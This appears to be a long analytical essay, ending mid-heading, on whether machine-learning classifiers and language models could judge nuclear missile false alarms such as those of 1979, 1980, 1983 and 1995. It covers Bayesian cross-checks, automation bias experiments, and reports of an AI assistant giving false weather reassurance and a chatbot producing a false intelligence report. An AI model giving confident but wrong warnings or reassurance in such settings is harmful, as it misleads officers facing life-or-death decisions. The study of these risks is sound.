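Several researchers have trained programs to identify rockets from their motion, with high reported accuracy. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, simulated noisy radar tracks of missiles and compared two methods of classifying them. One of these, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes, identified every missile in the test set. Singh, Padmanabhan and Agarwal (2014), in *Dynamic classification of ballistic missiles using neural networks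 and hidden Markov models*, classified five simulated missile types, each of which could fly a normal, high or low trajectory. In both studies the programs chose among known missiles, so the results don't show what they would do with a research rocket that flew like one.

A test with real rockets gave more errors. For *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (2021), Dichter collected the altitude and speed of 122 launches from three manufacturers' public webcasts. The program compares a short piece of an unknown flight with every stored flight and finds the three closest matches. It stretches or compresses the timing of each flight to get the best fit, which allows for motors that burn at different times or rates. The best version misidentified the manufacturer's rocket family in about 12 per cent of trials, although it made fewer errors with half a minute of data.

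| Rocket family | Stored launches | Correct after one reading | Correct after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 98% | 100% |
| B | 14 | 71% | 87% |
| C | 100 | 79% | 91% |

The program also classified each flight as low orbit, higher orbit or suborbital, meaning that the rocket falls back to Earth. It identified suborbital flights almost perfectly, but the collection held only nine of them, and that category would not distinguish a Trident from a Black Brant because both are suborbital. Stretching the timing could also hide a useful clue if the two rockets' motors burn for different lengths of time.

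Dichter attributes many of the errors to gaps in the data. When no stored flight resembles the new one, the program has to use relatively distant matches, which makes mistakes more likely. The Black Brant would have posed the opposite problem in 1995, because a close match was available but wrong.

### More examples and a sharper radar

Adding recordings of the Black Brant to the training data helps only as far as the radar can distinguish the two rockets. During the minutes when their tracks overlap, the score depends on the proportion of Trident to Black Brant examples that the builders choose. With 100 Tridents and 10 Black Brants, the score for "missile" would be about 0.91, and the classifier would still confirm. With 100 of each, the score would be 0.5, and the classifier would abstain.

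The training examples would become more useful once the fourth stage burned out. The classifier could learn that a research rocket coasts at that point while a missile usually accelerates, and it could then reject the alarm for a sound reason. The present-day run, which includes the 1995 recording, would therefore most likely produce "abstains, then rejects", provided the builders add enough simulated flights to supplement the few real ones.

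A sharper radar would provide new evidence earlier. A radar can separate two points along its line of sight if they are at least c / 2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies in the pulse. At 1 megahertz that distance is 150 metres, which is too coarse to measure a rocket, but at 100 megahertz it is 1.5 metres. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* explains that such a radar can estimate a target's total length while its motor is burning, and that the length helps to classify it. However, the radar may obtain only 10 to 20 measurements in that phase, which makes classification difficult.

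Suppose the radar adds length to the three features in the earlier example, and the Black Brant is 5 standard deviations shorter than a Trident. The rocket's distance from the Trident class rises from 1.37 to 5.2, above the four-feature threshold of about 3.9. The detector would reject it as unknown and refer the case to a person, even though the training data contained no Black Brant. If the training data also included examples of the rocket, the classifier could return "other rocket".

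Another technique measures a target's small movements, such as spinning or wobbling, from the frequency shifts they cause in the echo. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* explains that cone-shaped warheads usually spin to stay stable, while decoys and debris tumble. This difference would probably not have distinguished these two rockets, because research rockets commonly spin too. Researchers have tested such methods largely on simplified shapes. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, for example, uses simulated metal cones and cylinders.

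Even perfect identification of the rocket would not have established the purpose of its flight. A research rocket is much less likely than a Trident to be used as a weapon, but radar cannot show what is inside the nosecone.

### The notice that Norway sent

Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch in a note dated 21 December 1994 to foreign embassies in Oslo. The note listed one Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets, each of which could fly on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon local time. It also gave the areas where the stages would fall, the farthest about 1,800 kilometres north of Andøya. The ministry did not state how high the Black Brant would go. It also did not request a reply, so Norway could not tell whether the warning had reached a radar crew.

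The note may have been lost before it reached the operators, as Podvig believes, or someone may have registered it without realising that this rocket was much larger than the usual ones. The Independent reported that the two governments settled the matter by calling it an unfortunate "misunderstanding", which fits either explanation.

The notice would have changed the odds more than any radar measurement could. It covered 189 hours in total, about 2 per cent of a year. For illustration, assume a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a blinding shot that looks exactly like the Black Brant, a 90 per cent chance that the announced rocket flies as planned, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unannounced research rocket of this kind during the announced hours.

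| What the officer knows | Odds that the track is a research rocket |
|---|---|
| No notice has arrived | About 9 to 1 |
| A notice has arrived, and an attack could come at any time of year | About 83,000 to 1 |
| A notice has arrived, and an attacker would wait for those hours | 1,800 to 1 |

The last row allows for an enemy who reads the notice and uses it as cover for a missile launch. This makes the notice considerably weaker evidence, but it is still far more informative than no notice.

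None of the three hypothetical classifiers receives launch notices, so the sensor classifier would have returned "missile" whether or not the note had arrived. A person with the note could still have rejected the alarm. A simple program could also have compared the track's time, starting point and predicted landing area with the announced ones, then displayed the notice beside the alarm. It would need to cross off each rocket after its flight, since a notice for one Black Brant XII does not cover a second launch.

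| Change to the 1995 system | Probable result |
|---|---|
| None | Sensor classifier confirms |
| Examples of the Black Brant, same radar | Abstains during the overlap if there are enough examples, then rejects |
| Sharper radar and a detector, no examples | Abstains |
| Sharper radar and examples | Rejects |
| Launch notice only | Sensor classifier still confirms, but a person can reject the alarm |

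The notice was also by far the cheapest of these changes. Forden reports that American defence officials said the joint data centre the United States later proposed to Russia would have helped in 1995 only by making the notification easier to pass on.

Four years later, in January 1999, Russia's missile forces announced that their sensors had detected a Norwegian research rocket and confirmed that its path posed no threat, as the Jamestown Foundation reported in *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*. It was probably another Black Brant XII, since NASA was preparing to launch one from Andøya that month. Norway had changed its notification procedures after 1995, and the Jamestown Foundation credits the smooth outcome to better communication between Russia's foreign and defence ministries. It also suggests that the warning computers had become better at telling such rockets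 from missiles. By then the computers could have had a recording of the 1995 flight for comparison, so it is unclear whether the notice or the additional example explains the calm response in 1999.

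## How the people who doubted the alarms reasoned, and whether software could do the same

In each of the four replays, at least one classifier would probably have confirmed an alarm that people rejected within minutes. Those people checked the alarm against other sensors, other command posts, and what they believed about the enemy and their own equipment. Most of that information would not have reached the classifier that got it wrong.

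The evidence for how they reasoned varies in quality. Hart and Goldwater relied on interviews with Air Force personnel in the months after the June 1980 alarms. The main source for November 1979 is Defense Secretary Brown's memo to President Carter. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, could not tell from the memo what had happened and called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Petrov described his reasons in interviews years later, and outside analysts have had to infer what Russian officers thought in 1995.

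| Ground for doubt | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensors had detected nothing | Yes | Yes | The satellite's picture did not confirm a launch | Satellites had detected no launches (inferred) |
| The data made no sense | Partly | Yes | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Command posts had different data | No | Yes | Not recorded | Not recorded |
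| The attack was too small | No | Only in the first seconds | Yes | Not recorded |
| A surprise attack was unlikely | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes | Not recorded |
| The system was unreliable | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes | Not recorded |

### Working sensors that had detected nothing

In both American cases, the best argument against the alarm was that the satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles. Officers could check this quickly because the command posts displayed the sensors' own indications on the same boards as the computers' output, as Brown explained in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980. He wrote that the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because the sensors showed no sign of an attack.

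The argument assumes that the sensor works, that it should have detected the reported missiles by now, and that the suspected fault has not affected its data. Timing mattered in a less famous alarm on 21 June 1978, when a computer error at PARCS, a radar that tracks missiles in the last phase of flight, led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. Real missiles should already have set off the satellites and the other radars.

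The Mount Hebo alarm of 3 October 1979 was less clear-cut. The radar generated a high-confidence report that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, noted that Mount Hebo was one of three radars on the West Coast and that no second radar confirmed the track. The Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into a conference call, but decided against it because there was no confirmation and the predicted impact time was passing. Waiting for the impact time is a poor safeguard because the warning is useless by then.

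A lack of detections can greatly lower the odds of an attack. Suppose an officer thinks a reported mass attack is as likely to be real as false, but a satellite that would detect 99 per cent of such attacks has detected nothing. That would happen in 1 in 100 real attacks and in almost every case without an attack, so by Bayes' rule the odds of an attack fall from even to 100 to 1 against.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the satellite's link is dead even though its status light is green. The probability of no detection during an attack then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, and the odds become about 1 to 17. The table adds a radar with the same detection rate and the same chance of a hidden failure.

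| Sensors that have detected nothing | Odds of an attack | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None that could have detected it yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One satellite, certainly working | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| One satellite, possibly dead | 1 to 17 | 6% |
| Satellite and radar, with independent failures | 1 to 280 | 0.4% |
| Satellite and radar, with one fault that would disable both | 1 to 20 | 5% |

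In the last row, the radar adds almost no information because the main risk is a fault it shares with the satellite. An enemy could cause such a fault deliberately. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. A check on the sensors therefore has to distinguish a working radar that detects no missiles from one that has stopped reporting.

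The 1995 version of this argument was weaker. Analysts infer that Russian officers were reassured by their satellites, which had detected no launches from the American missile fields. Those satellites did not watch the submarines' patrol areas, so they provided evidence only against the larger attack that a single Trident might have prepared for by exploding at high altitude. This evidence would have grown stronger as time passed without a launch, because land-based missiles that needed the cover of the explosion would have had to launch before it faded.

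Software could do this kind of checking well. For each reported missile, a program would calculate the expected position and list every working sensor that should have detected it by then. Engineers can measure a sensor's detection rate on real test launches, so the check does not depend on simulated wars. The program would need sensor data that bypass the suspect computers, as SAC's direct links did. The message classifier has no such data, and in November 1979 the fusion classifier might have received only the simulated attack. A separate program on SAC's direct links would probably have caught both American errors within minutes. In 1983 such a program would have had no useful radar data for about 15 minutes, though it could have compared the satellites with one another.

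### Data that made no sense

According to Hart and Goldwater, three observations convinced the command posts in June 1980 that no attack was under way. No sensor had detected a missile, the display did not follow the sequence a missile launch would produce, and different posts were receiving significantly different indications.

The second observation depends on knowing what a real attack would look like. Some of the June data broke rules that hardly anyone would dispute. Within about a quarter of an hour of the first false reading, one display showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had all landed, without a single explosion. A programmer could write rules that an intercontinental missile cannot land a few minutes after launch and that missiles cannot vanish in mid-flight. But a real attack might also produce odd data, particularly if it had damaged the sensors or the links, so a rule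 strict enough to reject every odd sequence might reject a real warning.

Disagreement between the posts was safer evidence because it did not depend on the enemy's behaviour. NORAD was supposed to send every post the same assessment, so large, lasting differences pointed to a fault in transmission whether or not an attack was under way. Software can easily compare copies of a message. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD added programs after the alarms that traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input.

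Neither observation would have helped much in November 1979. Wright describes signatures that operators could only read as an all-out attack, and several command posts received the same data. The only anomalies in Brown's memo, which is in the file from Odom and colleagues, are the sensors that had detected nothing.

Bad data also do not rule out an attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the posts had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. They also doubted that checklists could cover every scenario, and left both questions open.

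### Treating "the system is faulty" as a hypothesis

A classifier with only the classes "attack" and "no attack" has no way to indicate that the equipment has failed. Officers could reach that conclusion without knowing which part was at fault. In the days after the alarm of 3 June, Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the Defense Department did not yet know what had triggered the display. The Mount Hebo alarm was also unexplained at first. Two days after it, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no evidence of a malfunction and said further investigation had made a decaying space object look less probable, although Hart and Goldwater later gave a rocket body as the cause.

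A program could reason in a similar way if it treated the attack and the state of the equipment as separate questions. There are four combinations, and each should produce different data. If the equipment works and an attack is under way, the sensors and the displays should agree. If the equipment is faulty and there is no attack, the displays may show anything while the sensors show nothing. The most dangerous combination, and the one that worried the senators, is a real attack with a faulty display. A program that allowed for this would not dismiss the sensors' warning merely because a display showed nonsense.

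Faults also have a higher prior probability than attacks, because they happen much more often. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If a real attack came once in 100 years, there would be about 250 such faults for every attack. But most of these faults would not look like an attack, so the program also has to estimate how likely a fault would be to produce the observed data.

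That estimate is hard to make for a fault that nobody has identified. A simple approach is to assume that an unknown fault produces random data. Suppose a fault is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 missile counts, while an attack is equally likely to produce any of 50 plausible ones. A plausible count is then 20 times as probable in an attack, so the odds in favour of a fault fall from 250 to 1 to 12.5 to 1. If a second, independent field in the message also has a plausible value, with the same 20-to-1 ratio, an attack becomes slightly more likely than a fault. If either value is implausible, a fault is almost certain.

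This program would have done well in June 1980, when the displays showed near-random numbers, but it would have failed in November 1979, when every field fitted a carefully planned attack. To handle that case, its builders would have had to anticipate a leaked exercise and include it as a separate kind of fault. The officers did not need to anticipate it, because they could compare the display with the sensors.

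### Assumptions about the enemy and the system

Petrov relied less on cross-checking. Besides the picture that did not confirm a launch, Podvig gives three reasons for Petrov's doubt. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension between the superpowers, he did not expect a real American attack to consist of only a few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and produced false alarms.

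The best-known argument, about the number of missiles, could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so they made no sense as the start of an all-out war. But they could have come from an accidental or unauthorised launch, an attempt to kill the Soviet leaders, or a limited strike meant as a warning. American policy had provided for limited nuclear strikes since 1974.

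The strength of the argument depends on how often a real attack would begin with only a few missiles, and nobody knows that. Suppose half of all false alarms report five missiles or fewer. If 1 in 1,000 real attacks would look that small, such a report is 500 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. If 1 in 10 would, it is only five times as likely.

The small number of missiles is a better reason to wait than to conclude that no attack is under way. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. Even if the five missiles had been real, waiting would have only slightly reduced the leaders' ability to retaliate, unless the missiles were aimed at them. Software should therefore keep the probability of a small attack separate from the urgency of responding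 to one. An enemy who learns that a program dismisses small attacks can exploit that.

A program can represent such arguments as a list of plans the enemy might follow. For each plan, it predicts how many missiles the enemy would launch, from where, in what order and at which targets, then compares these predictions with the reported launches. Computer scientists call this plan recognition. In the Mount Hebo case, a single missile heading for open water would have matched few attack plans, though Odom does not report that anyone used this argument.

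Adding possible attack plans to a program's list can raise suspicion as well as reduce it. In January 1995, a single rocket over the Arctic caused alarm because Russian planners feared that one missile could be used to blind their radars. Without that plan on its list, a program would have rated an attack less likely, but it would also have missed a real attack of that kind. The builders would have to get both the plans and their probabilities from intelligence officers, because no records of real attacks exist.

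Petrov was reasoning from a base rate when he judged a surprise attack unlikely. Podvig reports that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional conflict, so they could dismiss alarms that came without either. This reasoning fails in a crisis, when people most need a reason for calm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the American false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had come during serious political tension or Soviet missile tests. A program's estimate of the chance of attack could be unaffected by panic, but it would still have to rise as war became more likely, and someone would have to decide by how much.

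In 1983, the warning system's unreliability was a sound reason to doubt it. Podvig writes that Soviet warning systems had rather low overall reliability, that their operators understood this, and that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Software could support this reasoning with figures by recording how each alarm turned out. But Podvig also finds that the lack of systematic analysis limited what institutions could learn from past incidents. Unreliability also becomes a weaker reason for doubt as a system becomes more accurate.

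Such a record would need to distinguish confidence in a detection from confidence in an attack. During the Mount Hebo alarm, Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar had also produced a high-confidence track. The object was real, but it was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

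### Language models as advisers

Fixed checks and lists of plans cover only what their designers anticipated. A language model could in principle find a wider range of reasons to doubt an alarm. It can read manuals, exercise schedules and diplomatic notes, and identify which sensor should have reported by now. In 1995 it might have found Norway's launch notice, if someone had put the notice where the model could search.

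It is hard to test whether a model can judge a warning, because models are trained on accounts of the famous cases. Petrov's story appears in many books and articles, so a model given a description of five missiles and a new Soviet satellite system can recall the answer without weighing the evidence. A model may also learn from historical accounts of false alarms that nuclear warnings always turn out to be false. That is a reasonable guess on most days, but it would not help an officer identify a real attack.

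No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked language models whether a missile warning is valid. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied escalation instead in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They found that eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and that five runs of the same prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

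The closest experiment concerns severe weather. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed 117 cases based on real alerts from the US National Weather Service through an assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude. Of these, 69 had an active alert, 32 were controls without one, and 16 concerned places outside the United States. "False reassurance" meant describing conditions as calm during an active warning.

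| Access to alerts | Instructions to the model | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Those of the finished product | 0 of 66 |
| Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 |
| No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| No | Neutral, with an order to disclose that it could not see alerts | 31 of 69 (45%) |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the instruction to disclose the blind spot clearly did not solve the problem. Without the alerts, the assistant often treated missing data as evidence of safety. A language model at a command post could make the same mistake when a radar stopped sending data. Giving the model the radar's status would probably help more than instructing it to acknowledge its limits.

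The assistant also made the opposite error. When it had access to the alerts but only neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of the controls, compared with none under the finished product's instructions. Fadurudeen traced part of this gap to a single sentence in those instructions. Engineers would therefore have to test the exact wording of a warning adviser's instructions along with the model. The experiment treated the official alerts as correct and the assistant only had to pass them on, so it does not show whether a model can doubt a warning for good reasons.

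A direct test would need to disguise the historical cases. The experimenters could invent the countries and sensors, change the number of missiles and the cause of the error, and afterwards ask the model which real event each case resembled. They could then separately analyse any cases it recognised. A disguise can also remove too much. Turning Petrov's case into a story about a faulty flood alarm would hide its source, but it would also remove the enemy whose plans he was trying to judge.

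Each disguised false alarm would also need a matching case in which the attack was real and one or two facts were different. For example, in the false alarm a radar with a clear view has detected nothing, while in the real attack the missiles have not yet risen above the radar's horizon. Suppose a model correctly rejects 95 of 100 false alarms but also rejects 90 of the 100 matching attacks. It would score 95 per cent on a test made up entirely of famous false alarms, but it would return "attack" for 10 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms, a likelihood ratio of only 2.

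### How far to trust the sceptics

Senior officials did not always doubt an alarm. In a 1996 memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member, retells a story he heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Before calling the president, who would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes.

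In a second call, Odom reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches. Brzezinski had sensibly asked for confirmation, but nothing in the story suggests that he thought the alarm was false. The comparison with other sensors ended the alarm.

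The Archive dates these calls to 9 November 1979. The time of night and the rising count fit 3 June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also documents the call that Odom received during the Mount Hebo alarm. Gates told the story second-hand more than 15 years later and may have combined several nights, so his account is better evidence of how a senior official could react than of the exact sequence of events.

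In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that one of about thirty centres obeyed, while the rest recognised the error and did not follow the standard procedure. The order did not authorise a launch, but the result shows that even trained crews did not always doubt a false order. If the centres decided independently, one failure in thirty is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent.

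A perfect record can also be weak evidence when it covers few alarms. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that the American warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960, the year its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars began operating. NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning in all seven cases. A commander who wrongly believed one false alarm in three would still have about a 6 per cent chance of judging seven in a row correctly.

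Petrov's part may have been smaller than is popularly believed. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false without him. There is no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept it as a real attack or that the General Staff considered acting on it. Even if they had, the most serious step available would have been the preliminary command, which did not launch anything. The surviving record is thin, so the lack of evidence does not settle the matter. But if Podvig is right, the outcome depended less on one officer's insight than on a procedure that gave several groups of people time to doubt.

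The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because a sceptic was right, and none of them involved a real attack that a sceptic might have dismissed. The total number of cases is uncertain too. Odom called the June 1978 conference the third of that year, but the NORAD figures Marsh published list only two for the whole year.

A well-known failure of this kind of reasoning predates the nuclear age. On 7 December 1941, an American radar in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft. The officer who took the report was expecting American bombers from California, so he told the operators not to worry. His reasoning was plausible and resembled matching a radar track to a launch notice, but the aircraft were Japanese and about to attack Pearl Harbor.

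In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Measuring this risk would require officers to face convincing simulated attacks without knowing they were simulated, which would deliberately recreate the conditions of November 1979.

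## Whether operators would doubt a more accurate machine

All three hypothetical classifiers only advise, so a wrong verdict does harm only if a person accepts it. The officers who rejected the historical alarms worked with systems that had failed before. They might have been slower to overrule a program that had been right for years. The argument behind this worry has three premises:

1. The sceptics doubted the alarms partly because their systems often failed.
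2. A learned classifier would fail less often.
3. People are less likely to doubt a machine that has rarely failed.

If all three are true, operators would doubt a classifier's rare errors less than the older systems' frequent ones. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead to errors of commission, such as accepting a false alarm, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an attack because the classifier did not report it.

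### Whether past failures caused the doubt

The premise about past failures best fits 1983, when Petrov rejected the alarm partly because he distrusted a new system. Horowitz and colleagues note that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. If a system with a tenth of the false-positive rate had given him the same warning, the odds of an attack would have risen to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent, by Bayes' rule. An officer who reasoned perfectly would therefore have been more confident that the false alarm was a real attack.

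In the American cases, officers doubted the warnings mainly because working sensors had detected nothing. That evidence would have been just as strong if NORAD's computers had never failed before, but someone still had to look for it. Past failures may have encouraged officers to check the sensors, a habit Marsh attributed to NORAD's commander by 1985.

### Whether a learned classifier would fail less often

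A machine-learning classifier would probably be more accurate on routine events. In one trial, a filter for American warning satellites reportedly removed 80 per cent of false tracks. But the replays suggest that a classifier's worst errors would come from rare events, such as an unusual reflection or exercise data leaking into the live system.

Operators would have almost no experience of those errors. If a misleading new event occurs on average once in ten years, an officer who serves for two years has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one. That officer would have good reason to trust the classifier on ordinary tracks, but little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar event.

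### Experiments on trusting a reliable machine

Older research supports the premise that people doubt reliable machines less. In flight simulations described by Horowitz and colleagues, people with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems the system did not report, and followed the system even when their training suggested the aircraft was in danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

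During the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on trust with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

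People least familiar with AI had an estimated 19 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 29 per cent for people with some familiarity and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance by only about 1.7 percentage points. These figures measure how much the advice influenced people rather than automation bias, since changing an answer was sometimes correct.

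Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
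| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as distrust of algorithms, but it may exaggerate that distrust. They counted 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Their count therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the correct advice and there was nothing to change.

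The adviser's reputation affected the cadets but made almost no difference to the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. The result also supports the worry that military officers will defer to a machine with a good reputation even when that reputation is a poor guide to its accuracy.

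### How far the participants resemble warning crews

Experiments in other fields also find automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

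Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake or knowledge. Seven studies tested experts on tasks that matched their work and found much weaker evidence of it, or none.

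Warning officers are experts with a strong reason to be right, and they work in teams across several command posts, so the laboratory figures may overstate their automation bias. But the figures may also understate it, because the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, while a warning classifier might go years without a visible mistake. Participants could also check the easier pictures themselves, whereas an officer could not easily tell from infrared readings whether the source was a cloud or a missile. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

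The aircraft experiments did not measure errors of omission either, so they provide no estimate of how often an officer would overlook an attack the classifier missed. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Comparable figures for missile-warning crews have probably not been published.

### Trust without a record of accuracy

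In the spring of 2026, several trained people missed an AI error that nearly caused a clash between the United States and China. American forces, then at war with Iran, were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reconstructed the incident from four anonymous sources.

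An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Lillis and Cohen, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. One source said the report had "almost started a war". Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined it more closely and discovered both the error and the use of AI.

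This case supports the trust argument only in part, because nothing suggests that the chatbot had a long record of accuracy. Military officials seem to have found the error more credible because it appeared in a report format they were used to trusting. A classifier's output could seem more credible for the same reason if it arrived in a routine warning message. The officials also had time to look more closely because a ship moves slowly, whereas a missile warning might leave only minutes.

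A Soviet program called VRYAN had a similar effect on national leaders. The KGB designed it to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn when the Soviet Union might need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's results reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more likely to believe a numerical result.

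Several of Lillis and Cohen's sources thought young analysts were more likely to trust AI uncritically. The West Point results suggest the opposite, but those cadets had training in using AI. Experienced analysts may be at risk too. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage them from using the intuition they need to identify rare exceptions.

### The case for a more accurate machine

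Supporters of better warning software can concede that people will doubt it less and still favour it, because the number of false alarms people believe depends on how many the machine raises as well as how likely people are to believe each one. If an old system raised 100 false alarms in a century and a learned classifier raised 10, people would believe fewer false alarms from the classifier unless they were at least ten times as likely to believe each one.

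| System | Share of false alarms that officers accept | Accepted false alarms per century |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Classifier, with the same level of doubt | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Classifier, with less doubt | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Classifier, with much less doubt | 1 in 5 | 2 |

In this invented example, the classifier makes matters worse only if officers become more than ten times as likely to accept a false alarm. In the West Point experiment, a reputation for thorough testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers. That comparison favours the classifier, but reading a sentence in a survey is a weak substitute for years of experience with a reliable machine. The remaining false alarms might also be harder to recognise, because the classifier would have removed the easy ones.

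Fewer false alarms would also reduce fatigue. In 1983, American command posts held about five conferences a week on possible threats. If a classifier had safely removed 80 per cent of them, officers could have given far more attention to the one left each week. Frequent false alarms can make people stop using a warning system properly, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls "disuse".

Too much doubt about a machine can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

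Better software might also give leaders more time. If a warning leaves 15 minutes and software cuts the assessment from five minutes to two, leaders have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Horowitz and colleagues thought automation could provide this extra time and reduce false alarms if militaries designed it well and trained people to use it. But they warned that faster procedures can have fewer safeguards. They noted that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. A country with that priority might set a low alarm threshold, which would give up some of the reduction in false alarms.

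Whether better software gives leaders more time also depends partly on whether commanders use the minutes it saves to check the warning or to act sooner. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams (2026) raises the possibility that AI will shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up.

### What a promise of human control secures

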